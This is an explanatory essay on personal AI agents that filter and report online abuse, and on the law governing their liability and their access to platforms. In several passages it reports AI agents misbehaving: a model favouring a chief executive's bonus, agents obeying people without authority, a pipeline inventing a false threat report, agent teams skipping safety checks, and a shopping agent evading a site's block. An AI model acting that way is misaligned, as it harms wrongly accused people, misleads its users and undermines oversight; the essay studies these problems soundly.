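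2. Agents should follow open standards for communication and safety. Credentials would link each agent to a person or company that can be held to account, and clearinghouses would police dealings between agents.
3. Regulators should stop platforms from shutting out users' agents, a dispute that the next section takes up.

Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections, including that agents might never become reliable enough for wide use and that people might prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. They reply that moving towards advocates would be justified even if only some of the predicted harms occurred. The doubt about reliability has become less convincing over time, but the point about convenience is stronger, because Instagram's users can turn on its filter without installing anything.

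They also concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that the companies building these agents may later change direction, and that earlier attempts to decentralise technology often failed. They answer that agents can work across platforms and that small companies can build them without permission. But Block Party was a small company that built protective tools, and Twitter's API prices shut it out. An agent doesn't need an API if it uses a website as a person would, but a platform can try to block that too.

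Lange's proposal doesn't necessarily cover models that people run locally. A reporter who runs her own advocate would avoid relying on a company with a conflict of interest, but she might also have no company that owes her a duty.

People can also use agents for harassment. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates don't solve this, because an abuser's advocate would serve the abuser. Developers therefore need to limit what an agent may do to other people, even on its user's behalf.

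### When someone else holds the controls

Loyalty to the user is a poor guide when the person who gives the orders isn't the person the agent protects.

Suppose that parents install an agent on their 15-year-old son's phone to detect bullying. (The next section covers Sammy's Law, which concerns software that parents choose for this purpose.) A classmate threatens to tell everyone that the boy is gay. If the agent forwards the message to his parents, it reveals the secret to them before the classmate has told anyone. It could instead warn them that someone is threatening him, without repeating the secret, and show him the same warning. It could quote messages only when there is immediate danger, and share more with the parents of younger children. The boy should also know that the agent is there, because he may feel betrayed if he discovers it himself and move his conversations elsewhere.

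An employer has good reasons to pay for a reporter's agent, and may have security staff who can assess threats. But an administrator who can open her quarantine folder can also read the police officer's message and identify a confidential source. The agent might also favour the employer. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines how models respond to the incentives of the person they report to. In one trial, a model noted that cancelling a research programme would secure a $250,000 bonus for the chief executive. The paper notes that models can openly present such a bonus as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest. The employer should therefore receive only totals and the threats the reporter chooses to share, and she should keep her records if she leaves.

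The most dangerous person who could control the agent is an abusive former partner who has the user's password. He could let his own messages through, hide her friends' messages, and read or delete the evidence against him. The agent would mistake him for her. Its judgement would be a weak safeguard, since *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory over several weeks, documented agents complying with people who had no authority over them.

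Ordinary security measures would help more. The user should be able to see every device that has access, and evidence should have a separate password. Before anyone can delete evidence or turn off threat alerts, the software could wait a day and notify a friend she has chosen. It shouldn't announce the change on a phone her abuser might be holding, because he could become violent if he learns that she is locking him out.

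### How a wrongful report gets through

Suppose the reporter's agent is three models. The first mislabels the officer's profane message as a threat, the second writes a complaint saying that he has threatened her for weeks, and the third sends the complaint to the platform and to his police department. The officer loses his account, and the department suspends him without pay. Each model has done its own task, but none has checked whether the complaint is true.

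*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent using the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

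With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, software written by a manager and eight programmers caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software written by a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so more capable models didn't always have larger gaps.

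The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they did notice. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, and accounting for these three behaviours reduced it to 4. This explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

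Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught to 32 percentage points above an ordinary team's, back in the single-agent range. The specification alone helped less, apparently by making the agents more cautious.

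This evidence comes only from Claude models and doesn't cover abuse reports, but the remedy is easy to copy. One component should check the whole report against the original messages and have the power to block it. Its written standard could be that any report alleging a threat must quote it.

### Who is liable?

The officer will want compensation, which a safety lead can't pay. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent with a $100 limit who spends $150 may owe the difference. Software can't agree to act for anyone or pay damages, so the officer has to sue a person or a company.

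| Possible defendant | Main argument against it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter | The report went out in her name | Whether she approved it or could have foreseen it |
| The agent's developer | It let the agent accuse people without a check | Whether courts will treat the agent as a product or as something like a contractor |
| The model provider | Its model invented weeks of threats | Whether it owes a duty to people affected by another company's product |
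| The platform | It suspended him on weak evidence | How much protection the law gives its moderation decisions |

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by saying that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). The law doesn't determine how they should share the blame.

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and foreseeable harm resulting from the breach. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing UK law, notes that someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but can't foresee everything an agent might decide. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts have been able to rely on either the user's control or the developer's foresight, and that agents weaken both. The loss of developer foresight seems to be a smaller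 problem for protective agents. A developer can measure how often its agent reports harmless people, so it can foresee that some reports will be wrongful, even if nobody could have predicted a particular one.

Yao proposes using the agent's log to divide liability. If the reporter asked the agent to report threats but let it choose how, she would be like someone who hires an independent contractor and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer would bear most of the liability if it had let the agent file accusations without confirmation. The reporter would share that liability if she had knowingly given the agent unlimited permission. If she had only asked the agent to hide insults and it began reporting people for a purpose of its own, she would not be liable, but the developer would be, even if it had been careful.

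This proposal is not law, and other writers start from different premises. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. The deployer of a personal agent could be either the person reporting abuse or the company that runs the agent for her. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer can't blame a user for failing to intervene if the agent's design prevented her from seeing what it was doing. On that view, a developer is more exposed to blame if its agent files reports without showing the user.

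The officer could also sue for defamation, since the report made a false factual claim about him to other people. In the United States, he would probably count as a public official and have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That would be hard to prove if the person reporting him never saw the claim, though approving 40 reports without reading them might count as reckless. Many jurisdictions also protect people who complain to the police in good faith.

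Courts have begun to rule on false statements by AI, mostly in cases against Google. Heaton reports that a Munich court held Google liable in June 2026 for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that readers could check the sources. In July, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the suit's unusual theory for proving actual malice.

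Another US case could show what happens when a company ignores a complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene accuses Google of continuing to make false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he objected. A judge has let part of the case proceed, but Keene hasn't proved the allegations. In all three cases, Google presented the statements to the public as its own product. A complaint that an agent sends privately in a user's name is different, especially if she approved the wording.

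The model provider's liability is the least clear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt current law is adequate. A Senate bill would make developers liable for failing to limit their models' hacking skills, which wouldn't help the officer. A draft House bill might help, because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

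### What the blocked or reported person is owed

The reporter doesn't owe anyone her attention, so a private user can generally block people without explanation. Public officials are a partial exception in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that blocking someone can count as government action if the official has authority to speak for the government and is using the account to do so. An official's agent therefore shouldn't block constituents on its own.

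Reporting someone is more serious, and the EU's Digital Services Act gives the reported person rights against the platform. A platform that removes the officer's post or suspends his account must give reasons, and say whether it acted on a notice and whether it used automated tools. It should identify the person who complained only if strictly necessary. Except on the smallest platforms, he has at least six months to appeal, and software alone can't decide the appeal. He can also take the dispute to a certified independent body.

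These rules don't require the agent's developer to do anything for him, and he may not know that an agent was involved. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that other people know who is responsible. Such disclosure would be dangerous for someone hiding from a stalker. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose could be a compromise, because they can link an agent to an accountable person or company without publishing the user's name. Each report could be labeled as prepared by an agent and include a case number and the developer's address for complaints.

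The officer could then ask a person at the developer to compare the report with his original message. If the report was wrong, the developer should tell the reporter and send a correction to everyone who received it. Restoring his account wouldn't be enough, because his police department would still have a letter saying he threatened a journalist.

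## May a platform shut out a tool its user has chosen?

In the United States, a platform can usually shut out a tool, even one its user has chosen and paid for, because no general rule requires platforms to admit outside software. Since August 2026, though, it has been harder for a platform to treat such a tool's access as hacking, at least in the western states.

### How platforms keep tools out

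The simplest way for a platform to shut out a tool is to charge for its API. Twitter's lowest new price for Block Party was $42,000 a month. A fixed price hurts small tools most, since this one comes to 42 cents per subscriber for a tool with 100,000 subscribers and $42 for a tool with 1,000. A free tool such as TRFilter has nobody to pass the cost on to. Limits on API use can have the same effect, since a filter that may check for new messages only once an hour is of little use during an attack.

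Platforms can also forbid a tool in their terms of service. According to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, Amazon's terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools." On a social network, a similar clause could cover an agent that saves abusive messages as evidence. The platform can enforce the clause without going to court by suspending the user's account. The reporter in the earlier example might well put up with the abuse rather than lose the account her sources use to reach her.

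A platform can also block a tool by technical means. A browser sends each website a "user-agent string", a line of text identifying the software, and the site can turn away any software it doesn't want. It can also look for clicks that are too fast for a person, or redesign its pages so that a browser extension can no longer find the messages. Developers can respond with an update. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that the AI company Perplexity got past a barrier in less than 24 hours after Amazon put it up on 19 August 2025. A volunteer who maintains a filter in the evenings would probably take longer, and the filter's users would have no protection in the meantime.

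Finally, the platform can send a cease-and-desist letter and then sue. Against a small developer the letter is often enough.

### The law that protects filters

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, also protects the makers of filters. Section 230(c)(2)(B) bars liability for giving people "the technical means to restrict access" to material that is harassing or otherwise objectionable. The Act's definitions cover companies that supply software for screening content, so the developer of a protective agent could plausibly qualify for this protection.

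Courts have applied this protection to security software. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that an antivirus company was immune from a lawsuit by a software maker whose programs it had blocked. The same court narrowed the protection ten years later in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, holding that it doesn't cover a company that blocks a rival's product to hurt competition.

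In both cases, the company that sued was the one whose material the filter had blocked. These cases would help the developer a good deal if a sender sued because the reporter's agent hid his messages, but they don't settle what happens when the platform sues.

The provision has two other limits. It protects tools that restrict access to material, which describes hiding and muting well and blocking fairly well, but would have to be stretched to cover saving evidence, filing reports or writing replies. It is also only a defence against liability, so even if it defeated every lawsuit a platform could bring, the platform could still raise the price of its API or block the tool.

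### When the user says yes and the platform says no

In 2008 the company Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and as part of a promotion it sent invitations to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's IP address, the number that identified its computers on the internet. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

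Facebook sued Power Ventures under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the users' consent might have been enough at first. But it held that Facebook had withdrawn permission by letter and that the users couldn't restore it. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission.

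The comparison doesn't suit a tool that only screens its user's own messages, but the court's rule didn't depend on whether the tool did any harm. A company that logged in to the reporter's account to hide insults would also need the platform's permission once the platform had sent it a letter. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use is not hacking by itself.

### Zuckerman v. Meta

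Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to use Section 230 against this kind of threat. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would let Facebook users unfollow all their friends, groups and pages at once, in effect turning off their newsfeed. The extension raised the same legal question as an anti-abuse tool would. Meta, which owns Facebook, had already threatened to sue a British developer over a similar extension.

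The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed the case for Zuckerman on 1 May 2024. According to its *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the institute asked the court to declare that Section 230 protected Zuckerman from civil liability for releasing the extension or, alternatively, that the extension broke neither Facebook's terms nor the federal and Californian computer-crime laws.

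The court did not decide those questions. On 22 November 2024 it dismissed the case as premature, because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so Zuckerman could have filed again, but the Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded.

The Section 230 argument is therefore untested against a platform. Developers apparently have to build the tool, and perhaps release it, before a court will rule on whether it is legal. Few developers of free browser extensions will risk a lawsuit from Meta to get that ruling.

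### Amazon v. Perplexity

The next important case was about Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which has an AI agent called the Assistant that can find and buy things for its user. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart.

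The outcome depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out what to do next and send instructions back.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and the browser communicates with Amazon.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have barred the Assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that she called it a close question. She followed *Power Ventures* in reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, so it didn't matter whether Amazon's customers had. The order never took effect,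 because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The district court had asked whether Perplexity had permission to access Amazon's computers. The appeals court first asked whether Perplexity had accessed them at all, and concluded that it probably had not. "Access" means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer, never with Amazon's.

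Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they decided what the Assistant did in customers' accounts. The court replied that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. It reasoned that the Assistant couldn't be the one gaining access because the statute punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool, however advanced. The Californian claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

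The judges also worried that if Perplexity's access violated the CFAA, its customers might be guilty of helping it. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. As Ropes & Gray explain, the judges in 2016 had focused on authorisation and more or less assumed access. The new ruling was closer to *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court found no access where a browser extension passively collected data already on the user's computer.

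An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money can't repair. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found this argument weak and abstract and were not convinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

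Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity in court. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also supported it by joining EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* calls the decision "a win for user control".

The result is good for protective agents, but part of the reasoning is weak. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whether it is the user's tool or Perplexity's. The user set the task, but Perplexity's servers determined the clicks, so one could say that both were using it. The court relied mostly on the route the data took. In his comments on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a company that does enough for its users could still count as the one gaining access,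 though how much is enough remains undefined. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets, and wonders whether under the new reasoning it could have sued only the brokers.

### After the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. In its petition, summarised by MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and must be able to set the terms on which agents enter. The court denied the petition on 10 September.

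On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that now relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling was a preliminary judgement on the evidence then available. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, the main reason for that ruling would no longer hold.

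The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta declined. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

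Meta argued against Power Ventures and Zuckerman that a platform may shut out a tool its user has chosen, and now Amazon is shutting out Meta's own tool, Muse. The episode also shows that a platform may have little need for the courts. Amazon spent ten months trying to get Comet out of its store by lawsuit, but it started turning Muse away within a weekend.

Amazon argues that an outside agent should operate openly and accept a platform's refusal, as a food delivery app should if a restaurant doesn't want to take part. But a protective agent that identifies itself is easy to block. One that disguises itself may last longer, but it gives the platform a better case in court, and its user may lose her account when the platform finds out.

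### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit said its holding was only about "access" under the hacking laws and did not create a new legal regime for AI agents. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Contract claims can be effective. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting that data wasn't access "without authorization". But the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

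A protective agent's users have agreed to the platform's terms even if its developer hasn't, so the platform could sue the developer for inducing them to break their contracts. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here the platform's servers) and the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The platform could also act against the users. Goldman notes that if Perplexity isn't responsible for the access, its users may be. A social network would look terrible if it sued a harassed journalist for filtering her messages, so suspending her account is a more realistic danger.

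Agents that run wholly on a company's servers are also still at risk under the hacking laws. The table applies the cases to the ways a protective agent might connect to a platform:

| How the agent connects | Closest case | Risk under the hacking laws | What the platform can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser extension hides messages on the user's screen | *BrandTotal* | Low | Redesign its pages, or suspend the user |
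| An agent in the user's browser clicks "mute" or "block", guided by a company's servers | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Fairly low in the Ninth Circuit | Detect and block it, or sue over its terms |
| A company's servers log in as the user | *Power Ventures* | High once the platform has objected | Block the servers, or sue on several grounds |
| The company uses the official API | None, since the platform has given permission | Low while permission lasts | Raise the price or withdraw access |

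The designs that are safest in law don't protect people best. An agent in the reporter's browser can watch for threats while she sleeps only if she leaves her computer running. A browser extension also can't change what she sees in a platform's phone app, where many people read their messages. An agent on a company's servers could work all night and cover every device, but it most resembles Power Ventures.

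The ruling also binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. The circuit includes California, where Meta and Google are based, but X's terms send its disputes with users to courts in Texas. A judge there could find the reasoning persuasive or ignore it.

### Sammy's Law

So far the law has mostly determined when a platform can act against a tool for accessing it, but a few legislators want to require platforms to give tools access.

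U.S. Congress' *Sammy's Law* (2026) is the closest proposal to a right to a protective agent. It is named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died in 2021 from fentanyl-laced drugs after meeting a dealer on Snapchat. It would require large social media platforms to provide real-time APIs to third-party safety software. A child or parent could then let the software manage the child's interactions, content and account settings "in the same manner as is available to the child".

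Software with the same controls as the child could presumably hide messages, block senders and report them, and perhaps reply as well. The bill would also settle most of the problems in the table above, because an agent on a company's servers would have a legal right to connect. As introduced in the House in 2025, the bill would make safety companies register with the Federal Trade Commission and limit what they could tell parents to evidence of listed harms, such as harassment or a risk of suicide. The list is long, so this limit might not stop an agent from telling parents the secret of the 15-year-old in the earlier example, whose classmate threatened to out him.

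The House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved the House version. Jon Husted, Katie Britt and Mark Warner introduced the Senate version on 20 March 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee.

On 29 June, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a large package, by 267 votes to 117. The measure-by-measure summary by Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, doesn't include Sammy's Law. The package requires platforms to offer their own parental controls and orders a review of the industry's efforts to protect minors, but neither provision would open a platform to outside software. Britt was still campaigning for Sammy's Law three weeks after the vote, according to Knowles (2026), in *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools*.

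The KIDS Act has poor prospects. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) pointed to a competing Senate measure. In early August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, so Sammy's Law also has very little time left.

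Even if it passes, it will not help the reporter, because it covers only children. The ACCESS Act, which Warner proposed in 2019 and Congress has not passed either, would have allowed users of any age to let a third party manage their accounts.

### Utah and the European Union

Utah has gone further than Congress, with a slightly different approach. The governor signed its Digital Choice Act in March 2025, with a start date of 1 July 2026. The act requires social media companies to let users take their data elsewhere, including their connections and interactions with other people. Companies must also provide open interfaces so that other services the user picks can keep receiving that data.

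The Act is mainly meant to let people switch social networks without losing touch with their friends. A protective agent might use such an interface to read replies to its user's posts, and a rival network could compete by offering a better abuse filter. But copying a reply to another service doesn't hide it on the first one. Unlike Sammy's Law, the Act doesn't give outside software the same controls the user has.

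EU law has similar gaps. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give users and any third parties they authorise free, real-time access to the users' data. This duty covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but not X. However, it applies only to data that the user provided or generated by using the service, and it isn't obvious that a stranger's insult counts. It also lets an agent read but not act, so an agent could perhaps collect evidence but couldn't mute anyone.

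The same Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to connect with other messaging services on request. In principle, a rival app with a strong filter could receive WhatsApp messages for its user. This duty doesn't cover social networks, although the Act requires the European Commission to consider extending it to them.

Digital rights campaigners have asked for a broader duty in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law mainly about manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, and companies normally get time to comply after that. A European reporter who wants an agent this winter will therefore have to choose one that the platform tolerates.

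## Would leaving moderation to each user's chosen tools improve matters overall?

If every platform had to admit whatever tools its users chose, people who are abused would probably be better off, as long as the platforms also kept moderating for everyone. If the tools replaced platform moderation, many people would probably be worse off, because a personal tool changes only what its own user sees. There is little evidence yet about which would happen.

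### The case for middleware

The best-known proposal for middleware was mainly about the political power of large platforms rather than abuse. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2020 a Stanford working group led by Francis Fukuyama proposed "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". The group worried that a few companies controlled so much political news and opinion that they could sway an election, either deliberately or because somebody had manipulated them. In a later essay, summarised in Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*, Fukuyama and co-authors point out that democracies put checks on political leaders' power rather than trusting them to mean well.

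Under the proposal, users would choose among competing services, and the service they chose would make the decisions about fact-checking or hate speech that a platform's chief executive makes now. This has a legal attraction in the United States, where the First Amendment limits what the government can tell platforms to remove but doesn't stop people from choosing a filter.

Middleware could also put pressure on platforms. Leaving a social network is hard when your friends stay behind, and complaints from users who don't pay seldom change much. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2024) calls middleware "a feature request with teeth". When someone sent Tracy Chou a death threat, Twitter let her block the sender but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or retweeted the threat. She built that feature herself in Block Party.

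Zuckerman and Brickman also hope that platforms will copy popular tools, but their evidence is one anecdote. Their lab released Gobo, a tool that showed people why a post was in their feed, and within a month Facebook had added a similar feature. They doubt that Facebook copied Gobo, but think Gobo may have influenced a debate inside the company.

In a report written after an April 2024 symposium, Hogg and colleagues support middleware on several conditions. Platforms have to give the tools access, developers need a way to make money, and someone has to set privacy and security standards. They also expect the big platforms to keep removing illegal, violent and threatening content for everyone. That last condition makes the proposal much less radical than leaving moderation to users, and much easier to defend.

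Early critics argued that middleware would not stem toxic content and might even intensify it. Fukuyama (2021) replied to three such responses in *The Future of Platform Power*. He and his co-authors had conceded part of the point in their earlier essay, writing, according to Democracy Digest, that hate speech would still circulate, though with a more limited scope. That concession is reasonable in a plan to break up concentrated power, but it leaves much of the reporter's problem unsolved.

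### Data, money and other people's messages

Daphne Keller of Stanford University favours middleware, calling it a path forward "in a neighborhood full of dead ends". But in an article also titled *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), she listed four problems that its supporters had to solve first: whether outside companies can process a platform's enormous quantities of data, how everyone will get paid, who will bear the cost of curating content, and what happens to the data of users' friends.

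The first problem is serious for a service that builds a whole feed. Hogg and colleagues estimate that people post perhaps 500 million items a day on X, and a new feed would have to choose among them in a fraction of a second. A moderation tool only has to check what the platform has already selected for its user. For the reporter, that is about 2,000 messages a week, which a small company could easily handle.

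Paying for curation is a harder problem. Software can now read messages cheaply, so curation costs less than when Keller wrote, but people still have to handle appeals, disputes and unfamiliar slang. Hogg and colleagues report that volunteer labelling teams on Bluesky struggled with the number of requests, and that some disbanded after disagreements over moderation. They also warn that commercial providers might compete for users with the same addictive features that made people unhappy with the platforms.

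ProMarket's *Can Middleware Save Social Media From Big Tech?* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Madhavi Singh wants regulators to guard against such a relapse. Singh's safeguards include mandatory API access and structural separation, which in competition law usually means barring a company that controls a market's infrastructure from competing in that market. Without a rule like this, a platform could promote its own filter over everyone else's.

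The privacy problem affects protective agents directly because they read what other people wrote. When the police officer sends the reporter a private message, he agrees to let her read it, but not to share it with the company that runs her filter. Some tools may also handle data carelessly or maliciously. Zuckerman and Brickman mention online warnings that Reports+, a popular app that analyses Instagram accounts, collects its users' login details.

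One remedy Hogg and colleagues discuss is to run the outside company's software in a sealed environment on the platform's own servers. The platform already has the messages, and the software's developer would never see them. But this would be expensive for platforms, which are unlikely to do it unless they can profit or the law requires it. The filter would also run on the servers of the company it is meant to be independent of. A model on the reporter's own device avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

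### Sylvain and Zuckerman

Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks that supporters of middleware have misunderstood the problem. In *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2024), he calls their campaign laudable but mostly speculative. In his view, experience has disproved the theory that people can control what happens to them online, because platforms know far more than their users do. He wants enforceable limits on how companies design their services and on how they collect data for profit.

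Sylvain debated Zuckerman at a Knight Institute event on 27 March 2026. Sylvain is a fellow at the institute, which had represented Zuckerman in his case against Meta. Tyler (2026), in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*, reports that Zuckerman called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" but said it could show people that "another world is possible" and help build the case for wider reform. Sylvain replied that there was "a structural problem that middleware does not answer", and that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now."

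Zuckerman cited smartphones' weekly screen-time reports as a sign that people might use their devices more deliberately if given the chance. This is weak evidence, because a person can read such a report every week and change nothing, and choosing a filter takes more effort than reading a notification.

Sylvain's argument is strong where the platform itself spreads the abuse. Suppose a recommendation algorithm shows angry posts about the reporter to a million more people because those posts keep users scrolling. Her agent can hide the replies that reach her, but it can't find out why so many people are replying or make the algorithm stop promoting the posts. A limit on the algorithm's design might stop that promotion.

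Singh (2025) answers in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* that middleware is a structural reform too, since it would replace the platform's single algorithm with a market of competing ones. This is true of services that build feeds, if enough people switch to them, but not of a filter that one target of abuse installs for her own messages. Sylvain's criticism therefore still applies to most protective agents.

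Sylvain's claim that middleware distracts reformers is harder to assess. Congress has passed neither strong privacy laws nor bills that would open platforms to outside tools, so neither cause has obviously held back the other. Panellists at the same event discussed both kinds of proposal together. A reporter who is being abused online now can install a filter and still support limits on surveillance.

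### What users say they want

In their 2022 survey, Jhaver and Zhang asked 984 US adults to choose between having platforms remove a type of content for everyone and having a setting with which each person decides how much of it to see. They also asked about each approach separately:

| Type of content | Chose personal settings over removal for everyone | Supported removal for everyone | Supported personal settings |
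|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 52.4% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Violent content | 52.0% | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| Sexually explicit content | 55.3% | 66.2% | 72.1% |

Jhaver and Zhang conclude that more people prefer autonomy, but for hate speech and violent content the result is close to a tie, because the margin of error for a sample of this size is about 3 percentage points. The personal setting also included a "no moderation" level, so it attracted people who wanted no moderation from anyone. The last two columns are more informative because they show that large majorities supported both approaches.

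Some of the people most exposed to abuse were less keen to handle it themselves. For violent and sexually explicit content, women's odds of choosing the personal setting were about a third lower than men's. The survey asked about types of content in general, so it doesn't show what people would choose if the threats were addressed to them. It also asked about settings that a platform would provide, and people might feel differently about outside software.

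Americans may also have unusual views on moderation. Tech Policy Press' *What People Want From Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* describes surveys in several countries in which most people leaned towards platforms free of misinformation over ones where anyone can post anything, but the United States was an outlier, with more support for unrestricted speech. *People Are In Favor Of Social Media Moderation*, a blog post about a similar survey, reports that 35% of respondents thought platforms should take the lead in making social media safer, 31% said individual users and 30% said governments.

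### The work of protecting oneself

In 2021 Intel presented Bleep, a filter for voice chat in video games, with sliders that set how much misogyny, aggression and other abuse a player wanted to hear. Many people mocked the idea of adjusting racism like the volume, and one asked why the user should have to do the filtering. But a trans woman who played games welcomed it because she was tired of muting people one at a time.

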